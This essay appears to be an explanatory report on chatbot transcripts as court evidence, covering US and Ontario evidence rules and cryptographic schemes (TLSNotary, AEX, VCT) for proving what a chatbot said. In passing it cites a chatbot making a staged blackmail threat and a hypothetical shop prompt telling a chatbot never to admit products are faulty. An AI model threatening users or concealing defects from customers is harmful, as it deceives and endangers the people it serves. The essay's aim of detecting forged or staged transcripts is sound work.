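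The records used at Rinderknecht's first trial came from his phone, OpenAI and other companies, according to América TeVé's *Declaran juicio nulo tras punto muerto del jurado en caso de incendio*. He had also recorded his screen as he asked the question. A message that appears in a company's record, on a phone and in a recording would be extremely hard to fake. News reports of the two trials describe arguments about what the chats meant but mention no dispute about whether they were genuine.

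Prosecutors argued that the user's question about cigarettes was part of an alibi. An arsonist might ask it to prepare an excuse, but a smoker who had just seen a fire and was afraid of being blamed might ask it too. Prosecutors also used his screen recording against him. Recording the screen is usually a sensible way to preserve a chat, but here it made him look as though he was creating evidence.

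Rinderknecht's first jury split 10 to 2 for acquittal in June 2026. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) reports that one juror said she talked to the chatbot all the time and didn't think the logs proved anything. At the retrial, prosecutors relied more on location data and fire experts and less on Rinderknecht's anger at the rich, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*. The second jury convicted him on 20 November. CBS News' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case* reports that one juror told reporters he had at first believed Rinderknecht was not guilty and spent almost two days going back over the evidence. Because prosecutors changed their approach, I wouldn't treat the verdict as a success for chatbot evidence.

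*Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a civil case in Delaware, also depended on intent. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought a studio and promised the sellers up to $250 million more if the studio met certain targets. In March 2026 the court ruled that Krafton had dismissed the studio's leaders without valid cause. The court's account of events included the chief executive asking ChatGPT how to avoid the payment. The quality of ChatGPT's advice did not matter. A company that hands over its own executive's chats in a lawsuit will generally struggle to argue that they are forged, and courts often treat handing them over as evidence that they are authentic.

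### Logs that show what a chatbot did wrong

When a chatbot's conduct is in dispute, its exact words and everything that shaped them matter. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about claiming a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Because the tribunal can accept information that a court would have to exclude, its decision is little guide to how a chatbot transcript would fare under formal rules of evidence.

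The suits against Character.AI came closer to testing a disputed log. The company said that Sewell Setzer III had rewritten some of his chatbot's replies, while lawyers for two Texas families said that nobody had edited their clients' chats. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, proceed with most of her claims over his death. At that stage a judge has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling didn't authenticate any of the messages. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury had to decide who had written the disputed messages.

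At a trial, the person who had a chat would usually testify to it, but Setzer was dead. His mother could have described what she found on his phone, but only the company's records could have shown which replies he had edited. One of the company's own employees might then have certified the main evidence against it. Adam Raine's parents and Soelberg's estate could face the same problem with OpenAI.

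Lawyers also create transcripts by testing a chatbot before they sue, and the law gives them considerable freedom to choose which tests to disclose. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to hand over all their prompts and the resulting outputs. A district judge reversed the order because the prompts contained the lawyers' thinking about the case. The plaintiffs had to disclose the prompts they had relied on in their complaint, but could withhold protected ones they hadn't used. A court reached much the same result in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* in 2025.

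A lawyer may therefore be able to run a prompt 500 times, attach the worst reply to the complaint and keep the other 499 private. The company could search its own logs for the missing attempts if it knew which account the lawyer had used. A small business sued over a chatbot it had bought probably couldn't. A jury that sees only the worst reply can't tell how often the chatbot behaves that way, though there are good reasons to let lawyers prepare a case in private.

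### Proposed Rule 707

Since 2023 Furman's committee has been considering whether AI requires new rules of evidence. One of its drafts, Rule 707, deals with AI output that a party openly presents as such. Experts who testify in federal court have to show that their methods are reliable. A party might avoid this by having a technician run a program and read out its conclusion. Under Rule 707, the program's conclusion would have to meet the same standard as an expert's.

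The rule would not affect most chatbot transcripts offered as evidence of misbehaviour, because nobody offers the chatbot's reply as an expert conclusion. But it could well apply to the tools used to check a transcript. If a witness with no training ran a reply through a watermark detector and told the jury that ChatGPT had written it, the other side could demand proof that the detector worked.

The committee published a first version in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many critics objected to the term "machine-generated". WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, pointed out that the term literally covers a computer printout. National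 Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a trial lawyers' association was concerned about location data and surveillance footage, and that others worried poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. In a personal comment hosted on the website of the law firm Becker (2026), a past chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section attacked the premise, arguing that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion.

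The loophole seems real to me, and the objection about cost is the hardest to answer. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead and require notice to the other side. The new draft makes the cost problem worse because it would ordinarily require an expert and would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

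### The draft rule on fakes

The committee's other draft, Rule 901(c), covers items that one party presents as genuine and the other calls fake. The opponent would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated all or part of the item. The party offering it would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The woman's screenshot, which the judge thought 30% likely to be genuine, would pass the present rule but not this one.

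The main argument for the change is that jurors can't be relied on to spot fakes. The present rules assume that people can tell genuine material from synthetic, or at least notice when they can't, according to a paper by three Florida State University scholars (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). At a committee meeting in Boston in October 2026, experts from OpenAI and Meta warned that audio and video would become harder to authenticate.

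Opponents of the change reply that courts have rarely seen the problem. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) notes that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had reported dealing with a deepfake challenge. This argument is weaker than it looks because judges can't report fakes that nobody noticed. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* argues more convincingly that judges already have suitable rules and mostly need training in what AI can do. It also warns that people will dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

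Courts already have some defence against unsupported claims that evidence was faked. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. A lawyer who played Benjamin de Kraker's video about staging a ChatGPT page would face the same objection without some sign that the user had staged the chat in question. Most federal judges would give little attention to an unsupported claim of "deepfake", according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

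The draft has an odd gap for chatbot transcripts, because it covers text only if the opponent claims that generative AI fabricated it. The stricter test can apply if a forger asks Claude to write a false ChatGPT reply and pastes it into a screenshot. But if the forger types the same words into the page using the browser's developer tools, no AI has fabricated anything, and the old low standard remains. It would make more sense to apply the stricter test to any item that the opponent has real grounds to call forged, whatever tool the forger used.

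The stricter test could also hurt honest people. Under the committee's draft note, once there is evidence of fabrication, testimony from a witness familiar with the item will not ordinarily be enough. Someone whose chatbot account no longer exists may have only a screenshot and their own word. If the company being sued has erased its copy, it would be unfair to let the company benefit from the missing record.

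Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee has held the draft of Rule 901(c) in reserve in case the problem grows. At the Boston meeting, speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

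### Ontario's approach to prompts

Ontario is moving faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general draft rules for civil cases. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), the final text was expected imminently on 18 November. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected during the consultation that existing law could handle AI evidence.

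The court could require a party that openly offers AI-generated material to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to show that the output is reliable. If a judge finds that a party has offered such material without disclosing that AI generated it, the judge would presume it inadmissible. Like the American draft, this rule focuses on AI, so it presumably wouldn't cover a screenshot altered by hand either.

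Ontario differs most from the American cases in how it treats undisclosed prompts. Its committee accepts that a lawyer's prompts may be privileged, so the lawyer could refuse to reveal them, but the judge could then exclude the output. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gave Wilbur (2026) an example for *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. He said that asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different answer from asking it to compare their lack of productivity.

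Under a rule like that, a lawyer who offered the blackmailer's threat but refused to reveal the opening request would risk having the exhibit excluded. The 499 milder replies from a repeated test might still stay hidden, since a judge might ask only for the prompt behind the reply offered as evidence. To learn whether that reply was typical, the judge would also have to ask how many times the lawyer had tried the prompt.

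## Signed and notarised transcripts, 2023 to 2026

Someone who reads a transcript online can't question the poster under oath, but could check a digital signature if the chatbot's company provided one. Only the holder of the company's secret key could have produced that signature. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to add such signatures to conversations, and one way to get similar proof without the company's help.

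### A download button with a signature

In May 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab published a ChatGPT screenshot that it had edited to show how little such images prove. In the screenshot, ChatGPT was asked who won the 2020 US presidential election and replied that it got the point about fact-checking. The Lab wanted OpenAI and its competitors to offer a button to download a signed file.

The file would use the C2PA format, which OpenAI later adopted for images. When the chatbot replied, the company's server would write a list of statements about the reply, sign the list and keep a copy. The user could download the reply with the signed list attached. A reader's software would check the signature against the company's certificate, the same type of credential that secures websites.

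Taleuntum asked OpenAI for a similar button that spring, but the Lab gave more thought to context. It suggested that the file could record the model, the time, the prompt, whether a safeguard had replaced the original response, whether plugins had contributed, and whether the exchange was part of a longer discussion. In the crime-story example, anyone reading the threat would learn from the last item that other messages had come before it. Developers who built apps on a chatbot could add their own signed statements about what they had changed.

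The Lab noted that the existing C2PA tools handled pictures, audio and video, so text would need a container such as a PDF. It also noted that a file recording all this context might reveal too much about the user.

It also proposed a "hashes common", a shared database to which AI companies would send the hash and date of everything their products generated. Anyone could then look up a disputed reply. This would be of limited use for transcripts, because a single changed comma would defeat the search unless the database could match nearly identical text. A match would also show only that a product had generated those words at some time, and short replies such as "Yes, I did!" would match constantly.

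### Why an encrypted connection isn't proof

A user cannot prove what a chatbot said by saving the encrypted traffic between their browser and the chatbot's server, because of how web encryption works.

Secure websites use the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol. At the start of a connection, the browser and the server each pick a secret number and send the other a public value calculated from it. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public value to get the same shared secret, from which both compute the session keys. The server signs its part of this exchange so the browser can confirm that it has reached the real site.

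The server encrypts each message that follows with the session keys and attaches a short authentication code, also computed with those keys, so it doesn't have to sign the messages. The browser uses the same keys to check the code.

A correct authentication code is good evidence for the user, who knows that they didn't write the message themselves. It is no evidence for anyone else, because a user with the session keys could encrypt "Then think about who collects your daughter from school", compute a correct code for it and claim that the server had sent it.

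### How TLSNotary works

TLSNotary gets round this problem by splitting the session keys between the user and a third party, the notary, so that neither has a whole key while the connection is open. The chatbot's company doesn't have to do anything, because its server sees an ordinary connection. As Kalka and Kirejczyk explain in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024), the process runs roughly like this:

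1. The user and the notary each pick a secret number. The user adds their two public values together and sends the server the sum, as though it came from one person.
2. The server computes the shared secret as usual. The user and the notary each compute a share of it, using methods that let two people calculate a result together without revealing their inputs.
3. They encrypt the user's prompt together. The notary contributes its share of the key but never sees the prompt.
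4. When the reply arrives, they check its authentication code together, then decrypt it in a way that lets only the user read it.
5. The user sends the notary a commitment, a code that fixes the words of the conversation without revealing them.
6. After the connection closes, the notary reveals its share of the key so that the user can check that it followed the protocol.
7. The notary signs the commitment to the text and another that identifies the server. The user can show the text, or selected parts of it, to a verifier, who checks it against what the notary signed.

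The user has to commit to the text before learning the notary's share of the key. Otherwise the user would have the whole key in time to forge a reply and commit to that instead.

The commitment works one bit at a time. For each bit of the text, the notary creates two long random strings, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1, and the user can obtain only the string that matches the real bit. In ASCII, the letter "h" is 01101000 and "j" is 01101010. A user who received an "h" and later claimed it was a "j" would need the string that means 1 for the seventh bit. The user didn't have that string when making the commitment, so the "j" wouldn't match the commitment.

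These transcripts are reliable only if the notary is honest. A dishonest notary could sign a false record, which is why Kalka and Kirejczyk write that the verifier must trust the notary absolutely. A proof notarised by the accuser's friend is no stronger evidence than the friend's word. A journalist who takes the notary's place during the session gets excellent evidence, but readers then have to trust the journalist.

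A user could probably also notarise a months-old conversation by reopening it and notarising the data as it loads. That would be a much better record than a screenshot of the same page. It would prove what the company's server sent that day, but not that the model wrote every word. On Character.AI, for example, the notarised page could include replies that the user had rewritten.

TLSNotary also had limited compatibility in September 2024 because it supported only TLS 1.2, which dates from 2008. Its developers were still working on support for TLS 1.3.

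### What notarising costs

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) measured how much TLSNotary slows a model down. The paper deals with AI agents whose operators might tamper with them or impersonate them, as people did on Moltbook. Its system, VET, gives an agent an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the method for checking each one. A reader could then check that a post came from the named model and not from a person.

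A single notarised call to ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, took about 2.93 seconds in total, compared with 0.90 seconds for a direct call. The model's size had little effect on the delay, which grows with the amount of text and so with the length of the conversation. In a 32-message session with the same model, the first notarised message took 1.59 seconds (presumably excluding the time to set up the channel) and the last took 6.03 seconds.

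Notarisation added proportionally less delay to slower models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 4.59 seconds when called directly, 5.34 seconds for the first notarised message and 8.86 seconds for the 32nd. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically below threefold, which is fair for short chats, but by the 32nd message it exceeded threefold for four of the five models they tested.

These times are probably shorter than a home user would get, because the test computer had a very fast connection to a nearby notary. The public notary they tried accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data (roughly 700 words) and 16 KB of incoming data per session. Their own notary allowed 64 KB each way, which Kevin Roose's 10,000-word conversation with Bing would nearly have filled.

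The few extra seconds that notarising takes seem acceptable for someone who already suspects that a conversation will matter. Most people who end up in a dispute with a chatbot didn't expect one, so they would have to notarise every conversation or reload the disputed one afterwards.

Grigor and colleagues suggest reducing the need to trust any one notary by splitting the job between several organisations, or by running the notary inside a secure area of a processor that its owner can't easily tamper with. The second option added about 12% to the total time of a 32-message session. They acknowledge that an operator can still present an old proof as new, or notarise many replies and publish only one.

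The operator can also hide parts of the request, such as a private prompt or a password. A reader of a hostile Moltbook post might therefore learn that Claude wrote it, but not that the owner had told Claude to be hostile.

Even a fully disclosed request can mislead if the developer has added an assistant turn that no model wrote. The notary's signature would show that the developer sent the false turn and that the model replied to it, but a careless reader could easily think the model wrote both. Each earlier reply therefore needs its own proof that the model wrote it.

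### Signing at the provider's interface

If the company that runs the model is willing to help, it can sign replies itself, without a notary. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to do this for developers who use a model through a programming interface. The proposal is partly motivated by commercial fraud. Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services reselling access to well-known models. These services had appeared in 187 research papers, and almost 46% of the endpoints tested failed a check of which model was behind them. A bad reply from one of these services could easily be used as evidence against a company whose model didn't produce it.

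Under AEX, the provider adds a signed block to each response. The block contains hashes of the request and the reply, so the signature ties the two together. Anyone with the original request and reply can recompute both hashes and check them against the signed ones. A developer can also require a signature, in which case the service should return an error if it can't provide one.

The developer chooses whether the hash covers the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only certain named fields. This choice is useful because software between the developer and the model often adds harmless details, such as a tracking number. But a dishonest accuser could choose a mode that leaves out the messages, so that the signature covers the reply without the question. A reader should check which mode applied before relying on the signature.

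Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, so AEX needs a way to sign a stream. The provider starts with a code computed from the request. For each piece, it hashes the piece together with its position, then hashes the result together with the previous code:

new code = Hash(previous code, Hash(position, piece))

The provider signs the code it computes after the last piece. Suppose a reply arrives as "Never", "mix bleach" and "with ammonia". A forger who drops the first piece has to give the other two new positions and start the chain in a different place, so the final code won't match the signed one. If the forger cuts off the end of the reply instead, the final signature will be missing.

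The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way. A user with a signed checkpoint could have proved what the messages that Bing erased in February 2023 said up to that point.

Many apps change a user's request before passing it to the model, or change the reply on its way back. AEX lets each of these apps sign a receipt containing hashes of the text before and after the change and a label for the kind of change. If a shop's chatbot added "Never admit that a product is faulty" to every customer's question, the receipt would show that the shop had changed the request but would not contain the added sentence. An investigator could ask the shop for the full text it had sent and check that text against the hash, which is better than having to take the shop's word.

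The receipts reveal only the changes that intermediaries choose to declare. Guan says AEX can't prove that there was no hidden prompt or that the provider used a particular version of the model. A signature shows who signed, but if the signer is dishonest, it doesn't show that the signed content is accurate.

In the five scenarios tested, Guan's AEX prototype took a median of between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds to verify a response. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated provider in place of a real model, so they don't show how AEX would perform on a busy public service.

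### A hash chain for a conversation

AEX signs one request and one reply at a time. Xing and colleagues designed Verifiable Conversation Transcript, or VCT, in June 2026 to cover everything in a user's account, including edited prompts, regenerated replies and deletions.

VCT treats a user's message and the chatbot's reply as one unit, which I'll call an exchange. The six turns of the crime story make three exchanges. Each exchange gets a code computed as follows:

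code = Hash(code of the previous exchange, user's message, reply, model settings, file information, time)

The first exchange uses zero as the previous code. Each code depends on the one before it, so the last code depends on every word of the conversation.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a simplified version shows how they work. Suppose software has turned the content of the three exchanges into the numbers 412, 275 and 638. Each new code is calculated by multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the exchange's number, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 997.

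| Exchange | Number | Code | Number after the forgery | Code after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The chatbot agrees to play a blackmailer | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2. The chatbot asks who else knows | 275 | 86 | 276 | 87 |
| 3. The chatbot makes the threat | 638 | 313 | 638 | 344 |

The company has signed the final code, 313. A forger then changes one word in the second exchange, which changes its number from 275 to 276. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets 87 for the second exchange and 344 for the third. The third exchange stores the second one's original code, 86, so a checker can see where the mismatch begins. The forger can replace the stored 86 with 87, but can't make the company's signature on 313 valid for 344.

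The forger can defeat the toy hash by changing the third exchange's number from 638 to 607, which brings the final code back to 313. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find a replacement text that gives the same final code. VCT's prototype uses SHA-256, a standard function that produces 256-bit codes.

### Branches, accounts and two signatures

When a user asks for a new version of a reply, VCT keeps the old one and starts a second chain from the same point. The crime story therefore has two chains, one ending with the milder reply and the other with the threat.

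VCT combines the final codes of all the branches into a single code for the conversation, then combines the codes of all the user's conversations into one for the account. It does this with a Merkle tree, which hashes codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one code, the root, remains.

Suppose an account has four conversations, with codes A, B, C and D. The root is Hash(Hash(A, B), Hash(C, D)). To prove that C belongs to the account, the user supplies D and Hash(A, B). The checker hashes C with D, hashes Hash(A, B) with the result and compares the final hash with the signed root. The checker learns nothing about the content of the other three conversations. For an account with 1,000 conversations, the proof contains only about ten codes.

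After every change, the company's server computes the new account root and signs it. The user's device checks that the new root follows from the last one it accepted, then signs it too. The company can't easily disown a record it has signed. It also can't quietly rewrite an earlier reply, because the change would need a new root, which the company can't sign for the user.

The device normally keeps only the latest root and its signatures, while the company keeps the text. This is a serious weakness for an accuser, because if the company lost or erased the conversation, the user would have a signed root and nothing to compare with it. Users can guard against this by saving their own copy of the text.

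A dishonest company might also show one history to a user's phone and another to their laptop. VCT has the devices compare their signed roots once both are up to date, and treats two different roots as proof that the company cheated. This works for the user, who knows that both devices had finished updating, but much less well for an outsider. An honest account gets a new root after every exchange, and the check that Xing and colleagues describe for third parties accepts any two different roots with valid signatures. A user could therefore present Monday's root and Tuesday's root as proof of a fraud that never happened. A fair check would also have to test whether one root led to the other.

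### Deleting and sharing

VCT makes every change detectable but still lets users delete conversations. When a user deletes one, VCT replaces the conversation's code with a new one, computed from the old code, the time and a fixed encoding of the word "delete". The company can then erase the text. The account still contains evidence that the conversation existed and when the user deleted it, and anyone who kept a full copy could show that it matched the deleted conversation.

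VCT has no operation for deleting a single message or rewriting a reply, so it would prevent Benjamin de Kraker's trick of deleting his own first message. A company that wanted to let users rewrite replies, as Character.AI did, would have to add that operation and label the results.

Shared excerpts are the weakest part of the design. The user selects some exchanges, and their device checks that each one belongs to the signed account. The server then builds a separate hash chain from the selected exchanges, and both the user and the company sign its final code. Anyone who receives the excerpt can check it without seeing the rest of the account, even if the user later deletes the original conversation.

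Xing and colleagues say that a recipient can detect an omission, by which they mean the removal of an exchange after both parties have signed. The recipient can't detect what the user left out before signing, because the new chain by design contains no link to the unshared exchanges. In the crime story, the user could select only the third exchange, much as a ChatGPT user can share a single reply, and the threat would carry the company's valid signature.

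This is odd, because their own list of threats includes a malicious user who frames the company by disclosing a conversation selectively. A simple fix would be to add a few numbers to the signed excerpt, such as "exchange 3 of 3" and "2 versions of this reply". These would reveal very little about the user, and readers would know to ask for the rest.

### What VCT costs to run

Xing and colleagues tested a prototype on a laptop. With very little text and at most one existing conversation, the main operations took between 0.26 and 0.31 milliseconds. With 20 conversations and about 21 KB of text per exchange, adding, branching or deleting took between 8.5 and 9.1 milliseconds. Merging changes from several devices was slowest, at 58.3 milliseconds. A user already waiting seconds for a reply wouldn't notice these delays, although the figures exclude network transfer time.

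The codes and signatures took up 20,896 bytes. That was 0.9% of the conversation text when each exchange had 21 KB, and about 299% when each had only 41 bytes. A 21 KB exchange is long, as it includes a 16 KB reply of well over 2,000 words. With a more ordinary 2 KB per exchange, the codes and signatures would add nearly 10%. That still looks manageable, but the test didn't cover years of heavy use, during which signed roots and deletion records would accumulate.

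Managing users' keys could be harder than storing the codes. The user's device computes the signing key from a secret stored on it and the account password, so changing the password would change the key. Xing and colleagues leave replacing and cancelling keys to future work. Users forget passwords and lose phones, so a company would have to solve this before launching a similar system.

### Four ways to mislead a reader

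The table compares the designs on four kinds of deception. "Caught" means the forger can't produce a record that passes the check, assuming the signer is honest and nobody has stolen its key or broken the signature method.

| Design | Invented text | Altered text | Missing earlier turns | Staged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed download | Caught | Caught | Caught only if the file says that the exchange is part of a longer chat | Caught only if the file includes the instructions |
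| TLSNotary and VET | Caught | Caught | Depends on what the user reveals | Usually missed |
| AEX | Caught | Caught | Caught if the signature covers all the messages | Visible if the staging is in the signed request |
| VCT, whole conversation | Caught | Caught | Caught | Visible if the staging is in the messages |
| VCT, shared excerpt | Caught | Caught | Missed | Usually missed |

All of the designs deal well with invented and altered text, which a screenshot can't rule out. They do less about missing turns and staging, which don't involve forged text. Signatures might even make these problems worse, because a reader who sees a company's valid signature on a threat may well stop asking what came before it.

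The largest gap is that these schemes can miss hidden instructions. VCT's list of what each code covers includes the user's message, the reply, the model settings and any files, but not the system prompt, custom instructions or memories. If SentuBill had used custom instructions to make ChatGPT ask about the first week at high school, a VCT transcript wouldn't have shown them. In AEX, a developer's own system prompt is part of the request and the signature can cover it, but the provider may add more text without declaring it.

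A company could make its hidden instructions verifiable without publishing them by including in the transcript file a hash of everything the model received. If the conversation later ended up in court, the judge could order the company to produce the instructions and check them against the hash, so the company couldn't substitute a more innocent version. Custom instructions and memories belong to the user, so the file could include their text and the user could decide whether to share it.

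None of the designs shows how many times the user tried to get a given reply. VCT comes closest, because a whole conversation includes every regenerated reply. But someone who wants to hide 19 harmless replies can start a new conversation for each attempt and share only the twentieth.

A company's signature doesn't prove that a model wrote the words, because the company could sign text that an employee had typed. VCT's record of the model settings could help an auditor re-compute the reply.

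### Privacy and deniability

A signed transcript is useful to anyone who obtains it, including people the user never meant to show it to. At present, someone whose private chats leak can say that the screenshots are fake, and strangers will have trouble proving otherwise. Valid signatures on the chats would remove that protection.

Some secure messaging systems deliberately make it hard to prove to outsiders who wrote a message. Xing and colleagues designed VCT to do the opposite, because they wanted records that neither side could disown. The user's device signs the account root after every exchange, even if the user never expects to need proof. Police with a warrant could then obtain a suspect's conversations along with the suspect's signature on the account root.

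A signed download seems better for most people, because the company signs a conversation only when the user asks. TLSNotary can offer more privacy still. If a journalist acts as the notary, the journalist can be confident that the transcript is authentic without getting a company signature that would convince anyone who saw it. If the journalist's copy leaks, the user can still deny that it is authentic.

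Hashes can leak information even when the text stays secret. Guan warns that someone who sees the hash of a short or predictable request, such as "Am I pregnant?", could guess likely wordings, hash each one and look for a match. AEX lets the developer add a random number to the request before hashing, which makes guessing impractical as long as the number stays secret. The Harvard Lab's shared database would need similar protection, but a random number would also stop the public from looking up a reply, which was the purpose of the database.

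### Would companies sign?

A company that signs its chatbot's replies gives its critics evidence that it can't later call fake. A business facing lawsuits over those replies therefore has a reason not to sign them. OpenAI didn't dispute the wording of the messages in the Raine case, but it benefited from being able to choose what to confirm and when.

Signed transcripts would also benefit companies. If every user could get a signed copy for free, a person who posted a shocking screenshot but refused to provide the signed copy would look much less credible. Anthropic could have answered the false claim about a user "banned and reported to authorities" by pointing out that nobody had produced a signed notice. AEX may also appeal to providers because they lose money and reputation to services that pass off other models as theirs.

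Signatures help against fakes only if they are easy to get. If only paying customers could have them, honest people on free plans would look like liars, as would those whose conversations took place before signing began. Lawsuits may also reach trial years after the chat. Guan recommends that companies keep old public keys available for a while after replacing them, but a court might need to check a 2026 transcript in 2031.

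No major chatbot appears to offer signed transcripts as of late 2026. In June, Xing and colleagues wrote that existing platforms had no reliable way to verify what a model had generated, in what context and when. The nearest thing in use is the encrypted reasoning that some models return, which outsiders can't check. VCT and AEX are prototypes that need the chatbot company's cooperation.

TLSNotary is the only one of these methods that an accuser could try today without waiting for the company to act. The accuser would need special software, a notary that the reader trusts, and a chatbot server that accepts a version of TLS the software supports. For most people it would be easier to share a link and let a journalist watch them download the export.
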